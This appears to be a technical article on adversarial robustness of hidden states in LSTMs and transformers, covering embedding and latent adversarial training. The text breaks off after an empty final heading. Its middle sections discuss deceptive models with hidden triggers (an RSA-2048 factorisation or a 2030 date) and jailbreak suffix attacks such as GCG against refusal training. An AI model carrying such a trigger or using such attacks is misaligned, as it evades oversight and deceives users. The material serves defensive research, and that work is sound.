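# Adversarial robustness of hidden representations in sequence models

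## Sequence models, hidden states and adversarial training

A sequence model is a neural network that processes its input in order, one piece at a time. The pieces might be words in a sentence, samples of a recording or readings from a sensor. Between input and output, the model computes many vectors called hidden states, which hold the information it has kept from the sequence so far. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the output stays correct when someone makes the most damaging small change to the input or to a hidden state.

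Research on the problem began with images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong label, and called such inputs adversarial examples. By 2016 researchers were applying the idea to text, but a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. One workaround was to perturb the vectors inside the model instead. This raises the questions of which vectors to perturb and what a model gains from training under the perturbation.

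### One sentence through two models

A model might have to judge whether the review "The film was not good" is positive or negative. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each of the five words is one token. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a row of numbers from a table that has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) used embeddings of 256 numbers for film reviews.

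An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent model: it goes through the embeddings one at a time and updates a carried state at each step. The state has two parts, an output state $h$ and a cell state $c$ that serves as memory. At step $t$ the LSTM combines the new embedding $x_t$ with the previous output state $h_{t-1}$. In the form that *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (2019) gives, for a single layer:

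$$f_t = \sigma(W_f[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_f), \quad i_t = \sigma(W_i[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_i), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_o)$$

$$\tilde c_t = \tanh(W_c[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_c), \quad c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde c_t, \quad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much new material to add, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory to pass to the output state.

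When the LSTM reaches "good", it has access to "not" only through that word's effect on $h_4$ and $c_4$, and the right label depends on the gates having preserved that effect. The classifier of Miyato and colleagues computed the label from the final output state, a vector of 1,024 numbers. In their data from IMDB, a film website whose reviews are a standard test set, the average review had 239 words. Long texts were therefore severely compressed, since the roughly 61,000 embedding numbers for an average review could affect the label only through those 1,024.

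State-space models such as Mamba are also recurrent, but their update is linear in the state: $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, where $A_t$ and $B_t$ are either fixed or depend on the input.

A transformer handles the five positions side by side. Each position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding and to which every layer adds its output. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ as

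$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

The first addition comes from attention (MHA stands for multi-head attention) and the second from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Attention moves information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attention head as reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to that of another. So at any layer, the position of "good" can get information directly from "not", rather than through a chain of intermediate states. After the final layer, a language model normalises the last vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives a score for every possible next token. A classifier computes a label instead.

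Because the residual stream is a running sum, anything added to an embedding stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. There are also many vectors that can be perturbed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers, so five tokens produce 480 residual vectors above the embeddings.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the model puts less probability on the right answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated adversarial training as a min-max problem. For perturbations δ of size at most ε, it reads

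$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of examples $x$ with labels $y$. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation within the budget ε that raises the loss on this example most. This is the attacker's problem. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even this worst loss becomes small. Training alternates between the two, so each new perturbation targets the model as it currently stands.

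The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues worked on images and limited the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), while Miyato and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the ℓ2 norm). A budget of 0.1 in one norm is therefore not directly comparable to a budget of 0.1 in the other. To perturb a hidden state, one keeps the formula but replaces $x+\delta$ with $h(x)+\delta$, so only the part of the network above $h$ processes the perturbed vector.

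This objective is appealing because it is not tied to any particular attack. If the worst-case loss on an example is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted label, including perturbations nobody has thought of. But this holds only for the true maximum, and the inner problem is non-concave in a neural network, so practical training uses a strong perturbation that gradient steps can find. It often keeps the ordinary loss as well. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight.

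### Worst-case and random perturbations

Adding random noise during training is mostly a poor substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues show why with a single linear score $w \cdot x$ over $n$ coordinates, each of which can move by at most ε. If every coordinate moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions add up and the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. If each coordinate moves by +ε or −ε at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is then zero, and the typical shift is about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$ when the weights are of similar size. With 10,000 coordinates, the aligned shift is roughly a hundred times as large as the typical random one.

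Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a matching result for nonlinear classifiers. If the decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) is nearly flat, the distance to it in a random direction is on the order of √d times the distance in the worst direction, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. An average IMDB review has 61,000 embedding numbers, so this ratio would be on the order of 247 if the boundary there is flat enough for the theorem to apply. An attacker restricted to a randomly chosen subspace with only 1% of the dimensions needs a push about ten times as large as an unrestricted attacker does, which may still be small.

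Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial changes on images of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Training on random noise is also less effective than training on adversarial examples. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, a digit classifier got 89.4% of adversarially perturbed images wrong. Adversarial training reduced the error for this kind of network to 17.9%, while training on random noise with the same limit per pixel left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Miyato and colleagues made the equivalent comparison on text by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings, and every adversarial variant had a lower test error than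 every noise variant.

The cause of the gap is less settled than its existence. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to the near-linear behaviour of networks around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by counting a network's linear pieces along a line, and found significantly more of them in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This is evidence against the linear explanation for real networks. It does not change the measured difference between aligned and random perturbations, and the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues depends on a flat boundary, which is a different condition from a linear network.

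### Why text moved the perturbation to the embeddings

All of this assumes that the input can change by a small amount. A word is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, usually encoded as a one-hot vector, which is zero everywhere except for a single 1 at the word's position. Adding a hundredth of the vector for "bad" to the vector for "good" gives a vector that matches no word. The gradient still gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, but a small step in that direction doesn't reach another word. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that attackers face a further problem, because people notice an altered word or character more readily than an altered pixel.

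One option is to use the gradient only as a guide and substitute real words. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) took this approach in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, an early demonstration that altered sequences can mislead recurrent networks. They trained an LSTM on about 2,000 film reviews, with a dictionary of 10,000 words. They unrolled the recurrence into a chain of steps to compute how the model's output responds to each coordinate of each word embedding. They then replaced words one at a time until the label flipped, each time choosing the dictionary word whose difference from the original in embedding space most closely matched the damaging direction.

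Swapping an average of 9.18 words in a 71-word review was enough to change the LSTM's classification, and the attack succeeded on every training review. One review that opened with "I wouldn't rent this one" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", which is ungrammatical and still doesn't read as praise. The result is little more than a proof of concept, because the LSTM had fitted those reviews perfectly but reached only 78.21% accuracy on unseen ones, and nine words in 71 is not a small change. Papernot and colleagues left the grammar of the altered texts to future work.

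Miyato and colleagues dropped the requirement that the perturbed input correspond to words. They joined the embeddings of a review end to end into one long vector $s$ and added to it a perturbation $r_{\text{adv}}$ of length at most ε, which they approximated with a single gradient step. Training then minimised the ordinary loss plus

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid s_n + r_{\text{adv},n}; \theta)$$

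over the $N$ labelled reviews. A variant, virtual adversarial training, compares the output on the perturbed text with the model's own output on the clean text. It needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled reviews.

A fixed budget on embeddings has a loophole. Suppose training makes every embedding a hundred times longer and shrinks the next layer's weights to match. The model computes the same function as before, but a perturbation of length ε is now a hundred times smaller by comparison, and the adversarial loss falls although the model has become no more stable. Miyato and colleagues closed the loophole by replacing each embedding $v_k$ with a normalised one:

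$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \quad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \quad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j (v_j - \mathrm{E}(v))^2$$

where $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training text. The embeddings then have a fixed scale, and ε means the same thing throughout training.

Adversarial training visibly changed the word embeddings. Language-model pre-training had put "good" and "bad" close together because they fit the same grammatical slots. Miyato and colleagues report that "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" before adversarial training and the nineteenth afterwards. A small perturbation to one word's embedding could therefore no longer bring it as close to its opposite.

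Training can also make perturbations of hidden layers negligible by enlarging the activations, which may explain an early disagreement about where to perturb. Szegedy and colleagues improved a digit classifier only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer, and those at the higher layers seemed the most useful. Goodfellow and colleagues found it usually better to perturb the input, because unbounded hidden activations grew so large that the perturbation became negligible. The network of Szegedy and colleagues had sigmoid units, whose outputs cannot exceed 1. By the equations above, an LSTM's output state is also bounded, between −1 and 1. Its cell state and a transformer's residual stream are unbounded, so a perturbation budget for either one means little without a fixed scale.

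### Three measurements under one name

Papers use "robustness" to mean low error on clean held-out data, under a stated attack, or on shifted data, such as electronics reviews given to a classifier trained on film reviews. A model can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

Many older papers report only clean error, the error rate on unaltered test data. Miyato and colleagues, for example, give only clean error in their results tables, and their only adversarial measurements are curves of the loss under their own embedding perturbations. They offered the method purely as a regulariser, a way to reduce overfitting, and disclaimed any use as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an outside attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Citing the paper as evidence of resistance to attack therefore goes beyond what they claimed.

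Clean error and error under attack can move in opposite directions. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), training on reviews with substituted words made the attack succeed less often on IMDB, but accuracy on clean reviews gradually fell. Miyato and colleagues had seen clean error on IMDB decrease. The models differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but where the perturbation is applied probably matters. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared the options directly on transformers. Perturbing the embeddings significantly improved generalisation, while perturbing the input text or augmenting the data before training gave better robustness.

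Error under attack also depends heavily on which attack is used. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was 46% accurate against their strongest attack, which used the network's own gradients, and more than 64% accurate against weaker attacks without access to those gradients. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) observes that most earlier studies of text tested a model only against the attack used to train it, where improvement is expected. That paper tested models against attacks not used in training, and separately measured standard accuracy and performance on other domains.

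## What embedding perturbations and hidden-state perturbations each cover

An adversary can perturb a sequence model's embeddings or a hidden state further up. In both cases, the upper layers receive a hidden state that the clean input would not have produced. One way to compare the two perturbations is by the hidden states each can produce.

Let $e$ be the embeddings of an input, $h(e)$ the hidden state that the lower layers compute from them, and $g$ the rest of the model, so that the output is $g(h(e))$. Embedding perturbations with budget ε produce the reachable set

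$$R_\varepsilon(e) = \{\, h(e+\delta) : \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

and latent perturbations with budget ρ produce a ball around the clean hidden state:

$$B_\rho(e) = \{\, h(e)+\delta : \|\delta\| \le \rho \,\}$$

The lower layers stretch some directions of the embedding space and squash others, which determines the shape of the reachable set but not the shape of the ball.

### The same budget at two layers

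A model with two-dimensional vectors is enough to show the difference. Let $h = We$ with $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0.1)$, so the lower layer doubles the first coordinate and divides the second by ten. Let the output be $(1,5)\cdot h$, and suppose the clean output has a margin of 2 above the threshold at which the label changes.

An embedding ball of radius 0.5 becomes an ellipse of hidden states with half-axes 1.0 and 0.05. An embedding perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $(2, 0.5)\cdot\delta$, which is at most $0.5\sqrt{4.25} \approx 1.03$. A perturbation $\delta$ with the same size limit, applied directly to the hidden state, changes the output by $(1,5)\cdot\delta$, which can reach $0.5\sqrt{26} \approx 2.55$.

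| Perturbation | Hidden states covered | Largest output change | Model with margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding ball, radius 0.5 | Ellipse, half-axes 1.0 and 0.05 | 1.03 | Passes |
| Hidden ball, radius 0.5 | Disc, radius 0.5 | 2.55 | Fails |
| Hidden ball, radius 1.0 | Disc, radius 1.0 | 5.10 | Fails |

The hidden ball of radius 0.5 does not contain the whole ellipse, which extends to 1.0 along the first axis. The worst perturbation in the ball still does more damage than the worst one in the ellipse, because the output depends heavily on the second coordinate, and embedding perturbations barely change that coordinate after passing through the lower layer. The worst perturbation in the ball is about (0.10, 0.49). An adversary would need an embedding perturbation of length 4.9 to produce it, almost ten times the budget.

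Hidden-state perturbations aren't always stronger, however. If the output is $(5,1)\cdot h$ instead, and both balls have radius 0.5, the embedding ball moves the output by up to 5.00, while the hidden-state ball still moves it by at most 2.55. A model with margin 3 would now fail the embedding test but pass the hidden-state test.

The numbers 2 and 0.1 are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. For an invertible linear layer, the hidden ball contains the reachable set when $\rho \ge \varepsilon\sigma_{\max}$ and lies inside it when $\rho \le \varepsilon\sigma_{\min}$. Between these two thresholds, neither set contains the other. Here the thresholds are 1.0 and 0.05, and the "equal" budget of 0.5 is well between them.

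Real networks have nonlinear layers. For small perturbations, the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to $e$ takes the place of $W$. This matrix differs from input to input, so no single conversion between ε and ρ holds for a whole dataset. Some latent perturbations also have no equivalent embedding perturbation of any size. For example, a latent perturbation can push a coordinate of an LSTM's output state above 1, which no input embedding can do.

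Sequence length causes another mismatch. Miyato and colleagues limited the L2 norm of the perturbation over the whole review, while many later methods limit it separately at each token. On a 239-word review, a limit of 0.5 per token allows a total norm of $0.5\sqrt{239} \approx 7.7$. Two papers that both report a limit of 0.5 can therefore differ by a factor of about 15 in the total perturbation they allow.

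### The relaxation argument

A hidden ball contains many states that the embeddings can't reach. The main argument for training on it anyway comes from AI safety, where researchers worry about a model that behaves well on every input anyone thinks to try and badly on some input it receives later. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) considered adversarial training as a remedy, but observed that an adversary may be unable to write down the input that matters, because it could be a future situation that nobody can predict in full detail.

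Hubinger's hardest case, which he credits to his mentor Paul Christiano, involves RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody had found the primes when he wrote. A deceptive model could misbehave only on inputs that contain them. The model can easily check a proposed factorisation by multiplying, but an adversary who wants to trigger the behaviour during training has to factor the number. If someone later publishes the factors, they will eventually appear in the model's input during deployment. In Hubinger's more mundane version, the model misbehaves only when the date in its input is 2030.

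Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe an input, not produce one. He called this description a pseudo-input; an example is "The input contains a factorisation of RSA-2048". *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) applies the idea to the model's internal vectors and presents the method as a form of relaxed adversarial training. A perturbed hidden state serves as the description, since it is the state the model would be in if it had read an input that fits the description.

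For hidden states the argument goes as follows:

1. Any input that makes the model fail does so through the hidden state $h^*$ that it produces at the chosen layer.
2. A large enough ball around an ordinary hidden state contains $h^*$.
3. If the model behaves acceptably on every state in the ball, it behaves acceptably at $h^*$.

The model behaves acceptably on the original input without anyone having had to write that input down. In the RSA case, the adversary can skip the factoring and move the hidden state to where it would be if the check had succeeded.

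The argument is valid, but premise 1 holds only if the hidden state includes everything the upper part of the model uses. In a transformer, that means the residual vectors at all positions and any stored attention values from earlier tokens. In an LSTM, it means both the output state and the cell state. These cover only the words read so far, so a change to the fifth word of a sentence does not pass through the state after the third word.

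An embedding perturbation enters before the model's first layer, so the adversary must still find vectors that pass the check for the trigger. A perturbation that enters after the check does not need to pass it. This is probably the best reason to prefer latent perturbations for hidden triggers, although it assumes we know roughly where in the network the check happens.

Christiano set two conditions on any relaxation of this kind, and Hubinger quotes both. It must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a bad pseudo-input if one exists. Allowing perturbations in a large ball around the hidden state can violate either condition.

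### States that no input produces

Because a vocabulary is finite, texts up to a given length produce only finitely many hidden states, so almost none of the infinitely many points in a ball correspond to any text. This is consistent with the relaxation argument, which requires only that the ball include the dangerous states, but it means the test can reject a safe model. In the two-number example, the model with margin 2 is safe against every embedding perturbation of length 0.5, yet it fails on the hidden ball of radius 1, the smallest ball that contains all the states those perturbations can reach. Training would then work on the second coordinate with no benefit against that adversary.

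One defence of the stricter test is that engineers overbuild on purpose. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Stephen Casper, who works on latent adversarial training, compares perturbing a model's activations to designing a building for five times its maximum load. The analogy is reasonable, but a round ball applies the safety factor very unevenly. In the example, the ball of radius 1 extends to 20 times the reachable range along the second axis but only matches it along the first, so it provides no safety margin there.

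Hubinger's own version of relaxed training handles unlikely situations by weighting them. It approximates the probability of failure in use by

$$P(\text{fail}) \approx \max_\alpha \; P(\alpha)\, P(\text{fail} \mid \alpha)$$

where α is a description of an input and $P(\alpha)$ is the probability that an input in use fits it. A description that will never come true gets almost no weight. The product for any one description can't exceed the true probability of failure, so the approximation is an underestimate when failures are spread over many descriptions. A hidden ball has no such weighting. All states inside it count equally, and all states outside it count for nothing. To do better one would need a good estimate of how likely each hidden state is in use, and Hubinger regards the corresponding estimate for inputs as one of the difficult parts of his scheme.

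### A ball too large to satisfy

The second premise requires a "large enough" ball, but beyond some size no model can behave correctly on the whole ball. Suppose "The film was good" and "The film was not good" produce the hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$. If the radius is more than half the distance between them, the balls around them overlap, and the upper layers would have to classify the same hidden state as both positive and negative, which no choice of weights can do. Training can only fix this by changing the lower layers so that the two states are further apart.

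In a language model the problem is worst near the output. Let $z$ be the final normalised vector, and let $u_r$ and $u_w$ be the rows of weights that score the right token and a wrong one. If the right token scores $m$ higher, a perturbation of $z$ with length just over $m / \|u_r - u_w\|$ can reverse their order. We learn nothing about the model's tendencies from such a perturbation, because it writes the wrong answer into the state. Christiano excluded the equivalent case among pseudo-inputs. He allowed descriptions such as "an input that contains X", but not ones that stipulate the bad behaviour itself, since every model would fail on those.

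The radius must be large enough for the ball to include the dangerous state and small enough to exclude states for which a different answer is right. There may be no radius that meets both conditions. In the RSA case, nobody knows in advance how far away the dangerous state is.

### A search that stops short

Premise 3 is nearly a tautology, but training does not guarantee that its condition holds, because gradient steps may miss the worst state in the ball. A trigger may be particularly hard to find this way. If the part of the network that recognises the factorisation is a sharp threshold, the loss is flat until the perturbation crosses it, so the gradient does not indicate which direction to search. Targeting a specific failure makes the search easier, but someone has to specify that failure beforehand. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Latent Adversarial Training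 Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, where they perturb the residual stream of language models to elicit specific failures.

Hubinger's list of conditions for success has similar gaps. Evidence of unacceptable behaviour must exist whenever the behaviour is likely, the adversary must be able to find that evidence without much difficulty, and the evidence must convince the overseer. He thinks the extent to which these conditions hold depends on how good the tools for inspecting the model are. A latent adversary that follows the gradient is one such tool, and a fairly crude one.

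### Narrowing the ball

A common way to handle unreachable states is to stop using a round ball. One option is to clip each coordinate of the perturbed state to the range it takes on ordinary data. Suppose those ranges match the ellipse in the two-number example, so the first coordinate can move by 1.0 and the second by 0.05. The largest output change in the ball of radius 1 then falls from 5.10 to about 1.25, close to the 1.03 that embedding perturbations can achieve. Because this is below 2, the model with margin 2 correctly passes.

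Another option is to measure each neuron's perturbation in units of that neuron's standard deviation. If the two embedding coordinates vary equally, the hidden coordinates have standard deviations in the ratio 20 to 1. A ball in the rescaled units is therefore an ellipse in the original units, with the same proportions as the reachable set. With the right budget, this again gives the figure of 1.03.

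Rescaling and clipping both work so well here because $W$ is diagonal. If we rotate the hidden state by 45 degrees and rotate the output weights to match, the model computes the same function, but both hidden coordinates now have the same standard deviation, so rescaling each neuron doesn't change the shape of the ball. Clipping does little better, since each coordinate now ranges over about ±0.71 and the output can still change by 5.0. This matters for transformers because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the residual stream along with all the weights that use it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so its individual coordinates have no special status. Rescaling by the full covariance of the hidden states would deal with the rotation, but it would require estimating a much larger matrix.

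A third option is to perturb hidden states only along directions with a known meaning, such as the direction associated with refusing a request. Every perturbed state is then at least interpretable, and the search covers few dimensions. But this method can only find failures along those directions.

All these restrictions make the training task more feasible by weakening premise 2. A neuron that responds only to the factors of RSA-2048 would be inactive on all the data anyone had collected. Its observed range would be a single point and its standard deviation would be zero, so limiting perturbations by either measure would rule out the perturbation that the relaxation argument was meant to include. Restricting the ball to familiar states is sensible for resisting small disturbances of ordinary inputs, but it seems much less sensible for finding a trigger that no ordinary input contains.

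### What one token's embedding can dictate

Embedding perturbations avoid some of these problems, since every layer of the model processes them. But they can also do far more than text can. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much more by forcing small language models to output chosen sequences. He gave a model a context of random tokens and picked $t$ random target tokens. He then added a vector of unrestricted size to the embeddings of the first $a$ context tokens and adjusted it, usually for up to 300 gradient steps, until the model's most likely token at every position was the target token.

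The longest sequence Fort could force in half of his attempts grew in proportion to the number of tokens he perturbed:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa f \frac{a}{n}$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of each vector's coordinates that the attack could change, and $n$ is the number of contexts, each with its own target, for which one perturbation had to work simultaneously. The constant κ is therefore the number of output tokens that one token's embedding can control. It was 24 for a model with 70 million parameters and 119 or 128 for one with 1.4 billion, depending on which experiments were included in the fit. For the largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, it was 105. The effect weakened slowly with distance. In the 70-million-parameter model, up to 100 tokens of intervening text made no visible difference, and after 2,000 tokens the perturbed embedding could still control about eight output tokens.

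Fort also tried replacing tokens in the 70-million-parameter model, testing the whole vocabulary at one position after another. He needed about eight replaced tokens to force a single output token. Per input token, the embedding perturbation was about 200 times as powerful. Fort explains that an embedding gives an attacker far more to change. In this model, it has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 amounts to less than 16 bits. Per bit of control, however, token replacement was more efficient, needing about 8 bits for each bit of output, compared with 22 for the embeddings. He concluded that splitting input into tokens is a strong defence because it leaves an attacker few options.

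These results are from 2023, and the comparison is rough. The token search was greedy, fixing one position before moving to the next, so a better search might need fewer than eight tokens. The perturbations had no size limit, so the numbers don't measure what a small one can do. Without a limit, resisting the attack quickly becomes impossible, since no one could expect a model to withstand an adversary who can dictate a hundred tokens from one position.

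Fort also argued that some attackers can reach the embeddings in practice. Some retrieval systems insert documents into a model as vectors rather than tokens, and some models that accept images insert them the same way. These systems are exceptions to Miyato and colleagues' assumption that outsiders cannot reach the embedding layer. But someone who supplies only an image has to go through the image encoder, and so has less control over the vectors than Fort did.

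### Why embedding perturbations might help against real tokens

Most attackers can change only the text a model receives. Against a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, the typical attack is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get the harmful answer anyway. Many jailbreaks append a suffix of odd-looking tokens to the request. The added tokens put the prompt outside the embedding ball, which includes only small changes to the embeddings of a fixed number of tokens. It's therefore not obvious why embedding-space adversarial training should help against these attacks.

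Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation for a much simpler model. Their transformer has one layer of attention, without the softmax function that makes ordinary attention nonlinear. Its prompt consists of $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ followed by a query $x_q$. The labels follow a linear rule $y = w \cdot x$, with a new random $w$ for each prompt, and the model must infer the rule from the examples to predict $y_q$. The inputs come from a normal distribution with covariance Λ, and an embedding matrix $W$ turns each input of $d_0$ numbers into a vector of $d$ numbers.

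During training, the adversary can perturb the embedding of every example by up to ε. At test time, a different adversary can perturb each of the last $M$ raw inputs by up to ρ, before the embedding matrix acts on them. In the theory, this second perturbation represents a jailbreak suffix. The question is whether training against the embedding adversary reduces the error that the input adversary can cause.

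Fu and Wang could not solve the original min-max problem in closed form. They replaced its objective with an upper bound and solved that instead, assuming a particular starting point for the weights and infinitely small training steps. The trained model predicts

$$\hat y_q = \frac{1}{N}\, Y X^\top W^\top \left( W \Gamma \Lambda W^\top + \mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\varepsilon^2 I \right)^{-1} W \Lambda x_q, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{N+1}{N}\Lambda + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{N} I$$

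where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs and $Y$ is the row of their labels. The budget appears only in the ε² term inside the inverse. It works like the penalty in ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks a model's coefficients to make its predictions less sensitive to the data.

With the further assumption that $d \le d_0$, they prove that the expected squared error under the input attack is at most

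$$\mathcal{O}\!\left( \frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4} \right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$. For a given embedding matrix, a larger training budget ε lowers the bound. This is the link from embedding perturbations to input perturbations that the theory was meant to supply.

The link to language models is an analogy. If tokens are written as one-hot vectors, an embedding table is also a linear map, and the vocabulary is usually much larger than the embedding dimension, which fits the condition $d \le d_0$. Any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart, so an input ball of radius √2 around a token would contain every replacement for it. But one-hot vectors are far from normally distributed, and the theory's suffix attack alters existing examples in the prompt rather than adding new ones.

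The bound also doesn't guarantee that the robust model predicts accurately. As ε grows with $W$ fixed, the formula's prediction shrinks towards zero. A model that always outputs zero is perfectly robust, since no attack can change its output, and its error is a constant that fits inside the $\mathcal{O}(1)$ term. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned to resist the attack or simply ignores the examples.

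### The role of the singular values

According to the bound, an embedding matrix should have no very large singular values, which increase the numerator, and no very small ones, which reduce the denominator. The matrix from the earlier example, with singular values 2 and 0.1, has both problems. Without the attack factor and the hidden constants, its fraction falls from about 160,000 when the training budget ε is close to zero to 256 when ε is 0.5 and 16 when ε is 1. The training budget hardly matters for a matrix whose singular values are both 1, since the fraction is 2 when ε is close to zero and 1.9 when ε is 0.5.

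Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to prevent a scaling loophole, but the same loophole exists here. If every singular value grows by the same factor while ε stays fixed, ε⁴ becomes negligible in the denominator.

The singular values may matter less than the bound suggests. If $W$ is square and invertible, it cancels out of the prediction formula as ε approaches zero. The uneven matrix and the even one then give identical predictions and have the same error under attack, although their bounds differ by a factor of 80,000. At least in that limit, the bound depends on the singular values only because it is loose.

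Fu and Wang nevertheless turned the observation into a training method, which adds a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values to ordinary embedding-space adversarial training. They tried both methods on six small open language models with a budget of 0.05 per token, and attacked each model on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the results for GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose the tokens of a suffix. The attack success rate is an average over five tries per prompt, which a language model graded. Usefulness is the share of answers to ordinary requests that another language model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, corrected for length.

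| Model | GCG success, original (%) | With adversarial training (%) | With the added penalty (%) | Usefulness, original (%) | With adversarial training (%) | With the added penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
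| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Training on embedding perturbations clearly made the models more robust to attacks made of real tokens. GCG became less successful on all six models, and so did PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the whole request. But the training often made the models much less useful. Mistral's usefulness fell from 91% to 16%, so the concern about robust but useless models is a practical one.

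The evidence for the singular-value penalty is much weaker. The penalty improved the trade-off for Vicuna and Mistral, where usefulness rose by a lot and attack success rates rose by a few points in most cases. It also improved the trade-off for Llama-2, where attacks became less successful with almost no loss of usefulness. For Llama-3.1, it made usefulness considerably worse, and the success rate of another suffix attack, BEAST, rose from 4.4% to 9.0%. Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in the ordinary method but 0.1 in their own, and the lower weight could by itself explain why some models stayed more useful. When they varied the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models, the results showed no consistent trend. They attribute this to the optimiser, which rescales gradients, but one would expect the same if the penalty did very little. They do not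 report a run with the lower weight and no penalty, which would help to separate the two effects.

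## How a perturbation spreads through a recurrent state

A recurrent model applies the same update once per token, so a perturbation of its state passes through the same weights repeatedly, and more times in a longer text. In a transformer, a perturbation passes through each layer only once, each layer has its own weights, and the number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the text. The gain of a recurrent step is the factor by which it multiplies a perturbation. *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017) points out that reusing the same weights compounds any gain other than 1 exponentially. Over the 239 words of an average IMDB review, a perturbation grows about elevenfold with a gain of 1.01 and shrinks to about 9% of its original size with a gain of 0.99.

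### The product of Jacobians

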